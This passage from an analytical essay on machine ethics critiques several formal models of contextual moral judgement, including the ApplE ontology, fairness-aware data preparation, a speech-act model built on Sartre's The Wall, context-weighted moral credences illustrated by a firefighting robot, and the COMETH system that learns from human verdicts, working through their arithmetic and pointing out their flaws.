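If the total is below zero, the program labels the action morally wrong. Aijaz and colleagues give this rule without the scores, so the ones here are invented. Severity scores 1 if the consequence is mild and 3 if it is significant. Utility scores +1 if the consequence is good and −1 if it is bad, and duration scores 1 if it is short and 2 if it is long. A good intention and an upheld principle each score +1, and a violated principle scores −1. For the addiction, the total is 3 × (−1) × 2 + 1 − 1 + 1 = −5, so the program labels the prescription morally wrong.

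The pain relief gives a different total, 1 × 1 × 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2. The printed rule applies to each consequence separately and never adds the two together, so a single negative total is enough to label the action wrong. This causes problems in ordinary medicine. If a surgeon saves a woman's life by removing her appendix and leaves a small permanent scar, the scar scores 1 × (−1) × 2 = −2. If cutting her open counts as a violation of nonmaleficence, the total is −2 + 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the program labels the operation wrong. Different scores could avoid this label, but the rule would still never weigh the scar against her life.

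The rule also refers to an agent's intention without requiring that this agent performed the action. This makes no difference when the file describes only one doctor. But if the file described both the neurologist's call and a spiteful manager who repeated the diagnosis in the canteen, the rule as printed could use his malice to condemn her call. Adding that requirement would fix this.

### Acts that uphold one principle and violate another

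According to Aijaz and colleagues, a right action always upholds at least one principle and a wrong action always violates at least one. These conditions can't separate right from wrong, because many actions do both. The neurologist's call protects the passengers but breaks a confidence, and the prescription relieves pain but harms the patient.

The scores are meant to settle cases where an action upholds one principle and violates another. The printed rule applies only to these cases because it needs a score for each principle, so a cruel act that upheld nothing would need another rule.

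There is also a third label, "morally grey". One of the designers' test queries asks which actions both uphold and violate principles, and the answer is the class of grey actions. A query of this kind normally returns classes whose members *all* meet the condition, so the result means that every grey action upholds one principle and violates another. It still allows other actions to do both without being grey, such as the prescription, which is labelled wrong.

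The grey label applies only when the good and bad consequences balance, the principles upheld and violated balance, and the intention is neutral. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that this may exclude cases in which one side is only slightly better. Their own example is development in the Western Ghats, a mountain range in India, where farms, mines and roads would raise living standards but destroy forest. This case gets the grey label only if someone enters the government's intention as neutral, even though the government is trying to improve people's lives.

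For difficult cases, the designers suggest combining the ontology with a program that learns or that looks up similar cases. In Aijaz's painkiller example of the second approach, the program would classify the prescription as wrong if such a prescription had been judged wrong in six of the ten most similar cases on file. This requires deciding which contexts are alike instead of how to score each one, which is no easier when a small difference, such as a refusal, can reverse a verdict.

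Most of the evaluation tested whether ApplE works as software. Standard tools found no contradictions in it and none of the common design errors they look for. The designers also asked it questions, such as who acted, what the consequences were and which principles the doctor violated, and the answers matched what they expected. These answers show that the ontology can store and retrieve a description. They are weak evidence that the labels are correct, because the designers chose the cases, entered the moral features and already had an opinion about each verdict. The designers don't report comparing the labels with the judgements of people outside the project.

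The description of the doctor also has an important gap, because ApplE's main classes include an agent's intention but not what the agent knew. The doctor's ignorance is reflected only in the judgement that the prescription violated responsibility. If the manufacturer had misled every doctor in the country about the drug, that judgement would be unfair, and somebody would have to notice and change the entry by hand.

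### One tree for contexts and another for ethical requirements

A program that recommends people for promotion may learn from records of past promotions and pick up any prejudice they reflect. *A Conceptual Model for Context Awareness in Ethical Data Management*, by Elisa Quintarelli and four colleagues, describes how to prepare such records before a program learns from them. It uses the computer scientist Anind Dey's 2001 definition of context as any information that can characterise the situation of a relevant person, place or object. That is nearly as broad as the full informational context, so designers narrow it by drawing a tree.

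The branches of the tree are dimensions, such as the action (promotion, recruitment or dismissal), the person's role and the type of institution. A context is a choice of values for these dimensions, for example "action = promotion, role = clerk". A second tree lists ethical requirements, such as privacy, diversity and fairness, along with the attribute each one concerns, such as gender or race. Fairness divides into equality, which gives everyone the same opportunities, and equity, which accounts for people's different circumstances.

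Suppose a private company wants to promote some clerks to manager. If the designers choose equality, they delete the gender column and anything that hints at it, such as the number of pregnancies. If they choose equity, they need the gender column. They compare the numbers of male and female managers, and if there is a large gap, they add copies of the best female clerks' records to the data from which the program learns. With *M* men and *F* women above some minimum level of performance, the number of extra copies of each woman's record is

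⌈(*M* − *F*)/*F*⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up". With 60 men and 20 women, the designers add 40/20 = 2 copies of each woman's record, and the data then contain 60 records for each sex. With 50 men and 20 women, they round 1.5 up to 2 and get 60 records of women against 50 of men, so the balance is only approximate.

Quintarelli and colleagues suggest another formula based on the existing managers, ⌈(*M*′ − *F*′)/(*M*′ + *F*′)⌉, where *M*′ and *F*′ are the numbers of male and female managers. This can't do what they want, because whenever men outnumber women, the fraction is above 0 and at most 1, so it always rounds up to 1. A company with 90 male and 10 female managers would add one copy of each record, and so would a company with 51 and 49.

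Designers can also combine requirements. They might fill 60% of the posts by equity with respect to gender and 40% by diversity with respect to department. For ten posts that means six and four, but if there is only one post, they would round and fill it by equity.

In the example of the clerks, the first tree describes the same context whichever kind of fairness the designers choose, yet one kind requires keeping the gender column and the other requires deleting it. The context therefore doesn't determine the requirement. Quintarelli and colleagues say that a shortage of women among the managers suggests equity. That follows if one already thinks an employer should correct such a shortage, but someone who thinks promotion should depend on performance alone could accept the same figures and choose equality. The researchers come close to saying this when they recommend treating whether a measure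 correctly expresses a belief about justice and whether that belief is right as separate questions.

### A lie that turned out to be true

Neither the trees nor ApplE can easily represent somebody who is mistaken about the facts. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, make this the centre of their model. They keep two lists of facts, one for what the speaker believes and one for how things are. By comparing a statement with both, the program can classify it:

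| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it** | Objective truth | Erroneous truth (an honest mistake) |
| **The speaker doesn't believe it** | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

Their example is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), which resembles Kant's case of the murderer at the door. In the Spanish Civil War, Falangist soldiers ask a prisoner called Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. Pablo also wrongly thinks the soldiers would believe him if he said "Madrid".

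Causal rules determine what follows from each reply. For example, the soldiers search a place if they find it credible, and they kill Ramon if he is there. The program runs the same rules twice, once on Pablo's beliefs and once on the facts. A killing has a value of −4, and harm to Pablo −3.

| Pablo's reply | What he expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The family's house | The soldiers kill Ramon (−4) | They find nobody and harm Pablo (−3) |
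| The cemetery | They find nobody and harm Pablo (−3) | They kill Ramon (−4) |
| Madrid | They leave for Madrid and he escapes (0) | They don't believe him and harm him (−3) |

If Pablo says "the cemetery", he tells an erroneous lie, which the program evaluates under several theories. The Kantian theory forbids the lie because it is dishonest. Two versions of Constant's view permit it, the first because murderers have no right to the truth and the second because Pablo expects telling the truth to have a worse outcome (−4) than lying (−3). Consequentialism based on his beliefs forbids the lie because he thinks that saying "Madrid" and escaping would harm nobody. Consequentialism based on the facts also forbids it because Ramon dies.

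If Pablo names the family's house, he is honestly mistaken about where Ramon is, and he expects his answer to get Ramon killed. The Kantian theory, which here includes a duty not to enable killing, therefore forbids the answer, as do both versions of Constant's view. Only fact-relative consequentialism permits it, since the soldiers find an empty house and no other reply would in fact have turned out better. With the two lists, a program can give both fact-relative and belief-relative verdicts. It could do the same for the neurologist, who believes that her patient still drives a bus although he has resigned.

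The model represents what people believe much more crudely than whether they are right. The program treats any fact missing from a speaker's list of beliefs as something the speaker thinks is false. If Pablo had no idea where Ramon was and guessed "the cemetery", the program would classify the guess as a lie. The model also has no probabilities, so it can't represent Jill's belief that two drugs are equally likely to be the cure. And it leaves out the intention to deceive, so an actor who says "he isn't here" on stage would count as lying.

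The program's verdict can also depend on how the designers word a fact. In one variation, the questioner is a friend of Pablo's who has a private motive for killing Ramon but isn't "a murderer by nature", so the designers remove the entry that calls the questioner a murderer. The first version of Constant's view then forbids Pablo to lie. This is odd, because the friend still wants to kill Ramon, and Icard and colleagues themselves give murderous intent as an example of what forfeits the right to the truth. If the entry had recorded the questioner's intention instead of his character, the program would have permitted the lie.

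### The four descriptions compared

Only the nudging audit gets its account of context from information ethics, but Floridi's components can be used to compare all four.

| | Ganapini and Panai | Aijaz and colleagues | Quintarelli and colleagues | Icard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The software that nudges | Active agent, with a role | Omitted, though the company makes the decision | The speaker |
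| Patient | Children, and things such as democracy | Passive agent | People in the company's records | Whoever the soldiers harm or kill |
| Action | Nudges | Any action, with its consequences | A type of decision, such as promotion | Statements, silence and escape |
| Shell | The software's and the child's | Intention only | Omitted | The speaker's beliefs, but not habits or memories |
| Factual information | What the company knows about the situation | Entries about the event | The company's database | A list of how things are |
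| Envelope | The whole situation of use | Time, place and field | Role, institution and similar dimensions | Partly, through locations and other people's reactions |
| Infosphere | Long-term effects on society | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Who supplies the facts | The company, with checks by an auditor | Whoever models the case | The company, with designers choosing what to use | Whoever writes the scenario |

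The audit covers the most components but produces no verdicts. The other three can change a label or a dataset automatically, and each leaves out at least one component to make this possible. An omission can be harmless, since a tool for sorting promotion records doesn't need a clerk's childhood memories. But none of the three can detect when a relevant fact is missing from its input. Aijaz and colleagues accept that ApplE might omit something that would change a decision, though they don't expect this often.

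### Explaining a label and justifying it

Aijaz and colleagues prefer explicit rules to machine learning partly because a user can trace a decision back to its causes, which is a real advantage. If the surgeon asked why the program had labelled her action wrong, somebody could point to the −2 for the scar. That would explain the label but not justify it. She could object that a scar shouldn't count for so much, and the program contains no justification for that number.

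Some of ApplE's entries already contain part of the verdict. For example, entering the doctor's prescription of thirty tablets as a violation of responsibility adds a moral judgement to a fact. Two people who disagreed about the neurologist's call would probably disagree about whether to enter it as a violation of the driver's autonomy, and the program's output would only reproduce their disagreement. With the model of speech acts, they could agree on every entry about who said what, who believed what and what followed, and then see that they differ over which theory to apply, though the model wouldn't show who is right.

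The values assigned to outcomes matter as much as the choice of theory. Icard and colleagues set harm to Pablo at −3, but the harm might include torture, and someone could reasonably set it at −5. Pablo would then expect −5 from saying "the cemetery" and −4 from telling the truth, so the second version of Constant's view would no longer excuse the lie. The version of consequentialism based on the facts would now permit that lie and none of the other replies, because Ramon's death would be the least bad outcome. Both judgments would change even though Pablo, Ramon and the soldiers were in the same places with the same beliefs.

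## Letting context change the weight of ethical theories

People who agree about all the facts of Pablo's case may still apply different theories to it, and someone building a robot can't wait for them to settle which theory is right. One solution is to give each theory a weight and combine the results. Szabo and Modgil argue that these weights should depend on context too. They are suspicious of judgements made without regard to the setting, as information ethicists are, though they don't cite information ethics.

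### Credence and choiceworthiness

Moral credence is a number between 0 and 1 that represents either one person's confidence in an ethical theory or the share of a population that supports it. The credences in all the theories under consideration add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is the number a theory gives to an action to say how strongly it favours it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that someone who is unsure which theory is true should, if such numbers make sense, choose the action *a* with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

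EC(*a*) = Σₜ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*),

where *c*(*t*) is the credence in theory *t* and *t*(*a*) is the score that *t* gives to *a*.

Suppose the neurologist has 0.6 credence in a theory that considers only welfare and 0.4 in one that puts great weight on confidentiality. The following scores for her options are invented.

| Option | Welfare theory (0.6) | Confidentiality theory (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
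|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the company the diagnosis | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Say only that he must not drive | 9 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The neurologist should say only that he must not drive, although this is not the best option under either theory. Her choice resembles Jill's choice of the safe drug, but her uncertainty is about ethics rather than drugs.

If she followed the theory she found most plausible, she would tell the company everything. MacAskill and colleagues object that this method depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If they haven't decided how much more such benefits matter, their 98% may be spread over 98 versions of the view, with 1% for each. Utilitarianism is then the theory they find most plausible, even though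 they are almost certain it is false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Weatherson and Harman hold that what we ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on our beliefs or uncertainty about them. But a case from MacAskill and colleagues makes this hard to accept. Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but she isn't sure. Choosing the risotto can't be a moral mistake, but the foie gras might be, so there seems to be something wrong with choosing the foie gras even if animal welfare turns out not to matter.

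A more practical difficulty is that the scores of different theories need a common unit, which the neurologist's table assumes they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kantianism classifies acts as permitted or forbidden and doesn't include claims such as that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Even if it did, someone would still have to decide how one unit of Kantian wrongness compares with one unit of lost welfare.

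### Four kinds of contextual factor

Developers who want a machine to reflect people's values might ask the public about trolley problems or imaginary car crashes, and use the answers to estimate how much support each ethical theory has. Szabo and Modgil object that such scenarios leave out details that matter when the machine is in use. They describe four kinds of factor that should change the weight given to each theory, and say there may be others.

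- **Resource bounds.** Following a rule usually takes little computing, while comparing the consequences of many possible actions takes a lot, especially when other people's actions affect the result. A small robot in a hurry may therefore apply a rule well and predict consequences badly.
- **Uncertainty.** This is their point about the trolley problem, that consequentialist scores deserve less weight when remote consequences are hard to foresee.
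- **Novelty.** A rule may fail in a situation that its makers didn't expect, as with the ambulance and the park, so the weight of theories based on rules should fall.
- **Supererogation.** An action is supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond what morality requires, such as swimming out in a storm to save a stranger. An action that seemed required in a survey may turn out to be supererogatory when there are other options.

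Their example of the last factor is a self-driving car in a tunnel. In the survey, people say it should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, rather than hit three pedestrians. In the real tunnel, the car could also scrape along the wall, which might injure the passenger and would risk seriously injuring the nearest pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil think utilitarianism still favours swerving into the wall but that morality no longer requires it, so credence in utilitarianism should fall. It is hard to see why a utilitarian would prefer a probable death to the risk of two injuries. And if utilitarianism did favour the swerve, the extra option would show that people who chose the swerve in the survey weren't necessarily utilitarians, which is a point about how to interpret the survey.

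### Two burning rooms

Szabo and Modgil work out the consequences of their proposal with an imaginary firefighting robot called FROBO. FROBO is in a burning hospital in a blockaded country and can put out the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin, which many diabetics will need if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient who will die without help. FROBO predicts that the blockade will last, so it calculates that saving the insulin would save more lives. A more powerful computer would have predicted that the blockade would probably end fairly soon. FROBO also has a deontological rule to fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger.

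The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the deontological theory. Each contextual factor gives every pair of theory and action a number above 0 and no higher than 1, roughly measuring how reliable the theory's score for that action is in this setting. For the left room, the number is 0.1 for utilitarianism, because its score depends on a poor forecast, and 1 for the deontological theory, because its score doesn't depend on the blockade.

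Szabo and Modgil offer two rules for adjusting the credences. The product rule multiplies each credence by all its factors, while the minimum rule takes the smallest value among the credence and its factors. Both then scale the results to add up to 1.

| Left room | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reliability | 0.1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| New credence by the product rule | 0.13 | 0.87 |
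| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| New credence by the minimum rule | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both theories have a reliability of 1 for the right room, because FROBO can be confident that going in will save one person, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 under either rule. FROBO therefore gives utilitarianism much less weight when considering the left room than the right.

Suppose utilitarianism assigns a choiceworthiness of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, while the deontological theory assigns them 0 and 3. With the minimum rule, the left room's expected choiceworthiness is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and the right room's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. It would have done so without the adjustment too, because with the original credences the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 for the left room and 1.2 for the right.

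The two rules differ more sharply when both theories are equally unreliable. If each had a reliability of 0.1 for the left room, the product rule would give 0.06 and 0.04, which scale to 0.6 and 0.4. The minimum rule would give 0.1 and 0.1, which scale to 0.5 each, erasing the original difference in support. The product rule seems better here, since a problem that affects both theories equally is no reason to shift weight towards the less popular one. But neither rule's final weights show that both scores are now poor. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences by either rule, or that they should.

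### Overruling every theory

The weak Pareto principle requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too. The principle seems hard to deny, but Szabo and Modgil show that their method violates it.

In their example, the two theories are act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when the rules give no answer. The second theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient but no rule about insulin, so FROBO has to calculate the left room's score under that theory as well. FROBO is now even less powerful, and every score it calculates gets a reliability of 0.1. Only the two-level theory's score for the right room, which comes from a rule, gets a reliability of 1.

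The initial credences are again 0.6 and 0.4. For the left room, the two factors are equal, so the credences stay the same. For the right room, the product rule gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which scale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

| | Weight, left room | Score, left room | Weight, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
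| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, by one point each, yet the right room has the higher total and FROBO goes there.

This can't happen if the weights are the same for both rooms, because a room that leads by one point under each theory also leads by one point in any weighted average. With separate weights, we can give nearly all the weight for the right room to the theory that scores it 3, and nearly all the weight for the left room to the theory that scores it 1. The right room then wins, with a total near 3 against a total near 1. The same method works whenever one theory's score for the worse action is higher than another theory's score for the better one.

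To complete the proof, Szabo and Modgil show that suitable factors can produce any weights. For example, under the product rule, factors of about 0.074 and 1 turn credences of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.1 and 0.9. This shows only what is mathematically possible, and some of the factors might never occur in practice. The example of the two rooms is important because its factors are supposed to be realistic.

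### The comparison with Simpson's paradox

Szabo and Modgil don't think the violation counts against their method. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that appears in every part of a set of figures reverses in the total. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted men at a higher rate than women. By their account, every department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

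Suppose an easy department admits 70% of women and 60% of men, and a hard one admits 20% of women and 10% of men. If 100 men apply, 90 to the easy department and 10 to the hard one, 55 get in (54 + 1). If 100 women apply, 10 to the easy department and 90 to the hard one, only 25 get in (7 + 18).

The arithmetic is the same as in FROBO's case. The departments correspond to the theories, men and women to the two rooms, and the shares of applicants to the weights. This explains how the reversal can happen, but it doesn't show that the robot should act on the total. At Berkeley, the total would have misled someone who wanted to know whether departments treated women worse than men, and they should have looked at each department. If the comparison holds, it seems to support trusting the separate theories, which both favour the left room.

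The difference in weights also needs a justification. More women than men did apply to the hard departments, but entering a particular room doesn't make a theory more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relevant principle of decision theory, the sure-thing principle. If you ought to choose an action supposing that some event occurs, and ought to choose it supposing that the event doesn't occur, then you ought to choose it, provided that you have no influence on the event.

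The proviso matters because a choice can change how likely each outcome is. A student might prefer going to a party tonight to studying if she will pass tomorrow's exam, and also if she will fail it. But if the party cuts her chance of passing from 80% to 30%, she has a good reason to stay at home. FROBO has no such reason, because it can't affect which version of utilitarianism is true. If credence means popular support, the sure-thing principle applies less directly, but the reversal is no easier to defend, because the robot would be overruling supporters of both theories in the name of respecting their values.

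### Where the zero lies

The reversal also depends on where each theory's scale starts, as a check that Szabo and Modgil don't make will show. Subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, so that the left room gets 1 instead of 4 and the right room gets 0 instead of 3. The theory still ranks the left room higher, and by the same amount. With the same weights as before, the totals are

left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0

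right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.

FROBO now goes to the left room. The fire, the blockade, the robot's computer and the reliability of its calculations are unchanged, so context alone can't explain the reversal. Subtracting anything more than about 0.87 would have undone it.

If the weights are the same for every action, moving a theory's zero doesn't change the ranking. For a theory with a credence of 0.4, subtracting 3 from all its scores lowers every total by 1.2. In FROBO's case, the same subtraction lowers the left room's total by 1.2 but the right room's by about 2.61, because the theory has more weight there.

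MacAskill and colleagues distinguish between unit-comparable and level-comparable theories. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, the differences between scores are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Theories are unit-comparable if we can compare these differences across theories, for example by saying that the gap between two options is twice as large on one theory as on another. They are level-comparable if we can also compare the scores themselves across theories. MacAskill and colleagues leave level comparisons out of their book, and don't need them because they use the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil do need them, since their reversal requires the two-level theory's 3 for the right room to really be higher than act utilitarianism's 1 for the left.

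They could reply that the zeros aren't arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal that all moral theories place actions on one universal scale. If zero on that scale meant "morally neutral", a theory that scored the rooms 4 and 3 would differ from one that scored them 1 and 0, and it would be unsurprising that the two theories led to different decisions.

This reply is possible, but the scores in the example don't fit it well. Act utilitarianism gives 0 to saving the patient, and saving a life is hardly neutral for a utilitarian. Zero seems to mean only "the worse of the two rooms". The other theory's score for the worse room is 3, so its scale seems to start somewhere else. Szabo and Modgil say they don't consider how theories get their exact scores. This omission matters because their method depends on the levels of the scores as well as the differences between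 them.

The problem also arises when the theories disagree. In the first version of the example, the deontological theory gave the left room 0 and the right room 3. If we add 3 to both scores, the totals under the minimum rule become 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 for the left room and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for the right. FROBO then leaves the patient to burn. The adjustment was supposed to strengthen the theory that favours the patient, but it did so only in the left room's total, where that theory's score was now 3.

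The theorem still holds under this check, because separate weights can produce a reversal for suitable scores. But the check undermines the claim that the reversal shows something about context. Until someone sets each theory's zero point for a moral reason, the choice of room may only reflect how a programmer wrote down the scores.

### Doubting a theory and doubting a forecast

If utilitarianism is the claim that the right action is the one with the best consequences, FROBO's weak computer is not a reason to doubt it. A slow processor makes the robot's estimate of the consequences less reliable, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true or change how many people support it.

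Here too, the standard of correctness can differ from the method for meeting it. A utilitarian may think that consequences determine which room FROBO ought to enter, but that FROBO should follow a simple rule because its calculations are often wrong. She can recommend the rule without losing confidence in utilitarianism.

Szabo and Modgil could answer that their adjusted credences measure how appropriate it is to use a theory's score in a given setting, not how likely the theory is to be true. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but moving weight to another theory is a strange response to a bad forecast. If a weather forecaster is unreliable, we should be less sure that it will rain, but we have no new reason to care about something other than staying dry.

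FROBO could instead include its doubt about the blockade in the scores. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the blockade will last. If it lasts, the scores for the left room are 1 and 4, as before. If it ends soon, the insulin will be easy to replace, so suppose each score drops by 3 points, to −2 and 1. The expected scores for the left room are then −0.5 and 2.5, compared with 0 and 3 for the right. Both theories now favour the patient. With the original credences, the totals are 0.7 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so FROBO goes to the right. Subtracting 3 from all the two-level theory's scores still leaves the right room ahead by 0.5. The left room would be the better choice only if the robot were more than two-thirds sure that the blockade would last.

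This also explains the plausible part of Szabo and Modgil's example. Both theories favoured the left room because of the same doubtful forecast, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

A robot with a weak computer may not have time to calculate a probability during a fire. Its designers could test it beforehand and find, for example, that its political forecasts come true about half the time. If nobody can estimate the probability even roughly, FROBO faces the problem of cluelessness, and it can't learn what the consequences will be by lowering its credence in utilitarianism.

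Developers still have a good reason to let context affect credences. People who choose the utilitarian option in a trolley problem, where the outcomes are certain, may not want a robot to let someone die because of a guess about a blockade. If developers asked these people about burning hospitals, support for utilitarianism might be 0.3 instead of 0.6. The developers could then use 0.3 for this kind of emergency, as long as they used it for both rooms. The weights would depend on the situation but not on the action, so the weak Pareto principle would hold and moving a theory's zero point would make no difference.

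Szabo and Modgil's last example is closer to this. Sally is planning a holiday with the help of a language model, which reminds her that she usually prefers good-value hotels. She answers that the carbon footprint matters more this time, because the weather will be lovely and she will hardly be in the hotel. Szabo and Modgil describe this as a change in her credence in a consequentialist argument. It is more natural to say that one of her reasons has become weaker, as holists about reasons would expect, and that her opinion of consequentialism has not changed.

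### Ranking theories instead of weighing them

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) separate uncertainty about outcomes from uncertainty about ethical theories. The people responsible for a machine rank the theories by priority, with ties allowed, and each theory's evaluation of a plan depends on the probabilities of the plan's outcomes. The paper doesn't cite information ethics either.

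To choose between plans, the program checks each plan's possible outcomes for justified regrets. A regret is justified if, according to some theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects at the start. By this test, a company that researches a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives has nothing to regret if the research fails, but it would have a justified regret if it had made a beauty cream instead. The program chooses the plan with the lowest total probability of such regrets, and a higher-priority theory can block a regret that comes from a lower-priority one.

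In the test case, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In a small version, Hal has a 0.4² = 16% chance of surviving if he waits two hours for his delivery, while stealing gives a 60% chance that both survive. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and stealing −5. An absolute ban on stealing favours waiting.

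Kolker and colleagues then ran a longer version with different priorities. When Hal's welfare and Carla's had equal priority, the program had him steal the insulin, with a regret score of 0.109. When they added a ban on stealing with the same priority, he still stole it, but the score rose to 0.237. With a rule that allowed stealing if he paid for the insulin, he left as much money as he could, and the score was 0.147. That run also gave Carla's welfare a lower priority, so 0.147 and 0.237 aren't directly comparable.

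This method avoids the problem with zeros because it compares plans only within the same theory. If there are just two plans and the first is expected to do better under every theory, the method can't choose the second. But it can't adjust the priorities when the setting changes, and its computation can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Strict priorities also prevent compromises like the neurologist's. When Carla's welfare came first, the program made Hal wait at home, because even a tiny risk to Carla outweighed saving his life. In that version he had a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, and his delivery was more than three hours away, so he was almost certain to die.

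## Learning from human judgements which context matters

Before the program could advise Hal, people had to specify how much Carla's welfare counted compared with his. ApplE's designers likewise chose by hand which facts to record. Researchers could instead collect people's judgements of many cases and use a program to find which facts changed those judgements.

People's judgements also vary with their own circumstances. Contextual morality, as van Berkel, Tag and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, define it, is the set of moral convictions that a person or group has under particular circumstances. Of the 59 people whose answers they analysed, 29 thought that context affects their moral values and 26 thought it doesn't. One participant said that after a glass or two of wine it was easier to make a decision that would otherwise feel wrong. Another thought that people's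 values stay fixed and only the way they express them varies. (Some participants had read a fable first, but their scores on a questionnaire about moral identity hardly differed from the others'.)

van Berkel and colleagues want AI systems to look for the solution that best fits the user's current morality, within preset limits. But wine, like distraction, changes the judge and not what she is judging, so it is no reason for her software to change its advice. To learn which facts about an action matter to people, researchers have to vary the situation that people judge.

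### Grouping cases by people's answers

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built a system called COMETH to learn from human judgements which context matters. They used GPT-4 to help write 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action: euthanasia, killing to protect someone or something, lying to comfort someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. They recruited 101 people, mostly Spanish or French, and gave each of them 50 scenarios to answer with "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received about 17 answers.

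COMETH first sorts the scenarios by kind of action, then groups those within each kind that received a similar pattern of answers. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The recorded shares are 17.6% blame, 23.5% neutral and 58.8% support, which fits 3, 4 and 10 people out of 17.

To compare a scenario's answers *P* with a group's average answers *Q*, COMETH calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

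*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r*) × ln(*P*(*r*)/*Q*(*r*)),

where *r* runs over the three answers. The result is 0 if the two patterns are identical. A scenario joins the closest group if *D* is below 0.12, and otherwise it starts a new one. The farmer's group has averages of 8.1% blame, 33.2% neutral and 58.7% support, which gives *D* ≈ 0.06, so he belongs there. If 10 people had blamed him and 3 had supported him, *D* would have been about 0.87. COMETH also merges groups that become too similar, and it ended up with four to six groups for each kind of action.

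Morlat and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.12 by testing artificial samples of 1,000 answers each. With only 17 answers, chance has a much larger effect. By a standard approximation, roughly one scenario in eight would miss the threshold even if people in general judged it exactly as they judge the rest of its group. Some groups may therefore reflect who happened to answer.

Scenarios in the same group may share only how people judged them, so COMETH next looks for features that could explain the grouping. A language model reads the groups and suggests five features for each, described briefly and without moral terms, such as "food for family". It then marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario. A statistical model learns how much weight to give each feature when predicting a scenario's group, and COMETH's verdict is the most common answer in the predicted group. For example,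 the feature "explicit consent only" made COMETH more likely to put a case of euthanasia in a group that people mostly supported.

COMETH's weights, unlike ApplE's scores, come from people's answers, but a user can still look up which features led to a prediction.

### What the 60% figure compares

COMETH matched the most common human answer in about 60% of scenarios. When Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models for a verdict directly, the models matched it in only about 30%. This baseline is slightly worse than guessing at random among the three answers, which would match 33% of the time. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B, all of them open.

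The figure is low partly because the two smaller models often failed to give any of the three answers. Llama gave no usable answer in 20% to 55% of cases, depending on the wording of the instruction. The paper's detailed results seem to count these failures as matches, since Llama scores 100% on euthanasia under one instruction even though it never gave a usable answer there. Subtracting the failures leaves averages of about 45% for Qwen, 28% for Mistral and 16% for Llama. These average close to 30%, so the headline figure apparently counts unusable answers as wrong.

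Qwen always gave a usable answer, which makes it the fairest comparison. The table averages its results over the different instructions.

| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to comfort someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
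| All six | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did much better than Qwen on three kinds of action and worse on the other three. COMETH had learned from the participants' answers to other scenarios, while Qwen had seen none, so a fairer test would show Qwen some of those answers too.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of features. When the researchers used features they had built into the scenarios, the match was 90% for euthanasia and 94% for illegal protest, but only 44% for killing to protect.

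### An attacker nobody mentioned

COMETH's features for the farmer scenario include "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker". The scenario printed in the paper mentions a barn and the time of night but no weapon or attack. The language model seems to have added the attacker when it marked the features. That addition could reverse the verdict, because shooting an armed attacker may be self-defence, while the stranger in the scenario may only be lost.

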